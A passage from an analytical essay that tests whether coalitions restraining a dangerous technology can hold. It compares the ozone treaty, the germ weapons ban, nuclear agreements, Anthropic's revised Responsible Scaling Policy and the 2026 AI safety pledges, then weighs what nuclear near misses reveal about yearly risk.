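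Optimists and pessimists would need evidence from near misses, or from contained tests that try to make the technology's safeguards fail, to resolve their disagreement sooner. They could agree before each test which results would change their minds. A failed safeguard might persuade an optimist, but if the safeguards held, a pessimist would be reassured only about the kinds of failure the testers had thought to try.

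## What past agreements and pledges show

Four past cases are especially relevant to whether a coalition can hold: the ozone treaty, the ban on biological weapons, the nuclear agreements and the AI companies' pledges about their technology. In each case it matters how much a defector stood to gain, whether others could detect a breach, what the defector lost, and whether anyone relied on force, deceit or central power.

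### Why the ozone treaty held

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and the main cause of the damage was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

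Rich countries had little to gain by defecting. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if no other country took part, bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By those estimates, the benefits were 65 times the cost, whereas an actor in the ten-actor example gets back only 1 unit for every 4.5 it gives up. The United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, so its restraint is poor evidence of what a country would do in one.

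Substitutes also made it cheap to give up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements.

Poorer countries had more to lose by joining the Montreal Protocol. India and China wanted affordable refrigerators and at first stayed out. In 1990, members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett argues that the payments helped mainly by "ratcheting up" the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions, which they had already agreed to do, to making sure they kept paying poorer countries to cut theirs.

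Members also refused to trade CFCs with non-members, the kind of exclusion that Nordhaus later proposed for climate policy. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven states with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so outsiders stood to lose most of the market from the start. The penalty was enough because the gain from staying out was small. The same penalty might not deter a country that expected a dangerous technology to make it 10% richer.

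Some producers cheated anyway. Countries had reported no production of CFC-11 since 2010, yet emissions rose by about a quarter after 2012. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the rise in 2018, using air measurements from remote stations. A campaign group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and global emissions in 2019 were roughly back to their earlier level.

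Exposing the CFC-11 breach took about six years. A coalition facing a yearly risk of only 0.1% could tolerate that delay, provided the defector did not gain a decisive lead in the meantime. But distant stations could detect the CFC-11 because it stays in the air for decades. A hidden laboratory or data centre might release nothing that they could measure.

The offenders were also companies breaking Chinese law, so a national government could punish them. No one can do that when the offender is a government. The closest example is Russia, which admitted to the other members in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, donors paid to close its factories, and Russia, which needed the money, stopped production at the end of 2000.

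### The secret programme behind the germ weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Nearly 190 states belong to it, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto any response. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

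Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up little by joining. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because its officials considered germ weapons unreliable and it had nuclear weapons to deter attack.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant.

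Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for fourteen years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia faced no formal penalty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement soon broke down. In recent annual reports, the US State Department has judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

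Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the people near the plant suffered nearly all the harm from the accident. Escaped smallpox could have spread to countries that had kept their promise. A 0.1% yearly risk of such a disaster would have meant a 1.4% chance of one over the fourteen years before Pasechnik's defection, and a 1% yearly risk would have meant a 13% chance.

The Soviet Union may have acted partly out of fear. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he had believed the United States was also running a secret programme until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. The diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff later reported that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information suggesting that such a programme existed. If he was right, American deception encouraged the Soviet Union to defect. Inspections might have removed that fear, although Biopreparat,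 which employed so many people, also had its own reasons to continue.

Members later spent several years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. This is a version of the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The convention is therefore better evidence that a ban needs inspection than that bans are useless. Most members seem to have kept it, but most had little reason to break it, and an undiscovered programme would look the same as compliance.

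### A nuclear bargain with great powers behind it

Nuclear weapons offered a much larger gain, because they could protect a state from conquest. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today nine do.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A coalition on these terms is less strict than the one in the ten-actor example because it accepts five permanent defectors.

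Sharing civilian technology was risky too. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. A club that rewards its members with knowledge closely related to the forbidden technology could also make them more likely to pursue it.

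Inspectors sometimes missed cheating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme, part of it at a site they visited regularly. In response, members gave inspectors wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them.

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating early, but the international response did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 1992, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test, inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994 but expected a devastating attack on South Korea in return. Negotiations delayed the programme for some years. Sanctions made North Korea poorer, but China continued to trade with it. The coalition had more than a decade to respond before the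 first test and still found no response that was both safe and strong enough.

Other states did use force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. In Iraq, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined, secret weapons programme. These results fit the earlier comparison between a war that stops a defector for good and one that only delays it.

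The enforcers did not always keep their own agreements. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it complied. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A country deciding whether to give up a dangerous technology has to consider whether a later government elsewhere will withdraw the promised reward.

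Some of the biggest successes depended on a dominant power. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons work. Both gave way because they relied on it for protection and trade. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has been more effective than the record of sanctions imposed suggests, because countries dependent on the United States usually stopped before it had to impose any. Those that went ahead mostly had less to lose. His argument supports a club that excludes defectors, but only if its members control something that a potential defector needs.

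Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than Kennedy feared, but a dominant member and the threat of force helped produce that result. A coalition with neither could not count on repeating it. It is also unclear how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself achieved, because many members had security guarantees from a nuclear power or had never wanted a bomb.

### How the limits on American and Russian arsenals ended

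The United States and the Soviet Union were too strong to coerce each other, so their agreements depended more on reciprocity. From 1972 the two countries limited various missiles and warheads, and each used satellites to count many of the other's weapons. In 1983, the United States used satellites to find a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, although the end of the Cold War probably did as much as the treaties to make that possible.

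Reciprocity also ended some of the limits. In 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. After years of fruitless talks, the United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles. Punishing a defector by defecting too, as the ten actors would, has this weakness.

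New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the two governments did not replace it.

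In November 2026, after a summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). It promises talks on nuclear risks but gives no timetable, according to News Made Clear's *White House publishes Trump, Xi and Putin peace declaration after Shenzhen summit* (2026).

These treaties lasted for decades between hostile governments, which is some evidence that rivals can police each other. But they limited weapons without abolishing them, so neither side had to trust the other with its survival. Disputes over other issues also undermined them. A coalition facing a 0.1% yearly risk has to last much longer than New START's fifteen years. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year for reasons unrelated to the technology, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century without a break.

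### A company's promise to pause

AI companies have made promises without a treaty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the best-known one. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did. In the ten-actor example, an actor that keeps such a promise while the other nine defect would do better by defecting too.

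Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

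Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that evidence of danger would lead to regulation, but policymakers had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
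- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers, for example, is "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.

Whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe depends on where the danger comes from. If the least careful developer sets the risk, as in Polborn's model, the pause does not directly lower it. If each of ten developers adds 0.1% a year, the pause lowers the total from 1% to 0.9%. Continuing to develop AI would then be safer only if the company's research and influence cut the other nine developers' combined risk by more than a ninth. Anthropic's argument depends on an effect of roughly that kind, which would be hard for outsiders to measure.

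Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. A player in an assurance game behaves this way, but the second condition is hard to meet. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of providing such evidence, there would be a 59% chance that all five did. One secretive rival would release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

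The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges by AI companies worthless. These critics also ask why any other company should commit to something that Anthropic would not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's defence that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

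That defence describes fear of rivals, but a company that only wanted to keep growing could offer it too, so the policy's history is more informative. Anthropic says it introduced stricter safeguards in 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first. Anthropic changed the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very expensive. We would expect this from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's work on treaties, which argues that actors keep commitments that require little of them. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change rather than cheating in secret, so rivals and governments at least know that the promise has changed.

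### The Paris Call and its absentees

Later pledges brought in more companies but asked them to give up less. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised strong internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

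The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

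*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. It does not list xAI as either a signatory or a non-signatory. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord, so they were not refusing every pledge. Still, the Paris Call lacks the two governments with the most power over AI development, and a club without them could do little to exclude a defector in either country.

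Developers that signed the declaration promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", share information about serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. They agree only to explore whether a formal system for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

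No signatory of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* has agreed to forgo a technology, so there is not yet a coalition to defect from. A company could build a system with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, disclose that risk, and keep every promise in the document. Still, common tests and incident reports would make it easier to detect breaches of a stricter agreement later. The version on the French president's website (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word.

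Companies have since made more pledges. In December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that had agreed to ten principles for responsible development, after talks that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles. Companies evidently find such promises easy to make. Their conduct when a promise becomes hard to keep would be better evidence, and Anthropic's change of policy is one of the few examples so far.

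### What four cases cannot settle

The table compares the cases on the same four questions.

| Case | Gain from defecting | Could others see a breach? | What defectors lost | Force, deceit or central power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small, with cheap substitutes | Yes, in the air, after some years | Trade, or prosecution at home | National governments punished companies |
| Germ weapons | Small for most states | Rarely | Almost nothing | Soviet deceit, and perhaps American |
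| Nuclear weapons | Large for threatened states | Often, but not always in time | Trade, aid, sometimes the facilities | Air strikes, sabotage and pressure from great powers |
| AI pledges | Potentially very large | Policies yes, conduct only partly | Reputation | None so far |

Past agreements are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show that the ozone treaty succeeded because it had trade penalties or that the germ weapons ban failed because it had no inspectors. The ozone treaty also had payments and cheap substitutes, rich countries wanted to avoid the danger anyway, and the gas could be traced to its users. We cannot tell which of these the treaty could have done without. Even four clear successes would prove little, because a type of agreement that fails half the time has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding four times in a row.

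The sample is also biased. Diplomats tend to pursue agreements that seem achievable, and historians write more about treaties than about negotiations that never began. The sample also can't include a coalition whose failure killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. And none of the four cases involved most of the world giving up a very profitable technology because of a small chance of disaster, which is the problem this coalition faces.

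The same history of nuclear near misses can support opposite conclusions. In 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1983, another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Pessimists see two occasions when avoiding nuclear war depended on one person, while optimists see people and safeguards working under pressure. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) describes a similar disagreement, in which one camp treats the absence of any nuclear attack or accidental explosion since 1945 as evidence that people handle dangerous technology well.

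The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 92% at a yearly risk of 0.1% and 44% at 1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

It may be weaker still, because people can only look back on disasters that left survivors. In the comments on Buck's post, Lukas Finnveden gives an example in which humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If it is competent, it has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, a 20% chance of a disaster that only 5% of people survive, and a 10% chance of extinction. If it is incompetent, those chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. If survival counts as evidence, people in an undamaged world should think humanity is 87.5% likely to be competent. If it doesn't, because observers were bound to find themselves in a world with survivors, the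 figure is only about 52%.

Philosophers disagree about which method is right. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replies that the choice matters less for disasters that would leave most people alive. No human-caused disaster has killed even 10% of humanity, although such a disaster would have left survivors to record it. This is somewhat reassuring about mid-sized wars and accidents, but it is less informative about a technology whose first serious failure would leave no survivors.

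Near misses could help narrow the range if historians knew how close each one came. Suppose one serious incident happens every ten years. If each has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.1%, and if each has a 30% chance, it is 3%. To choose between those figures, researchers would need to know what other safeguards would have remained if Arkhipov or Petrov had decided differently, and many of the records that might show this are still secret.
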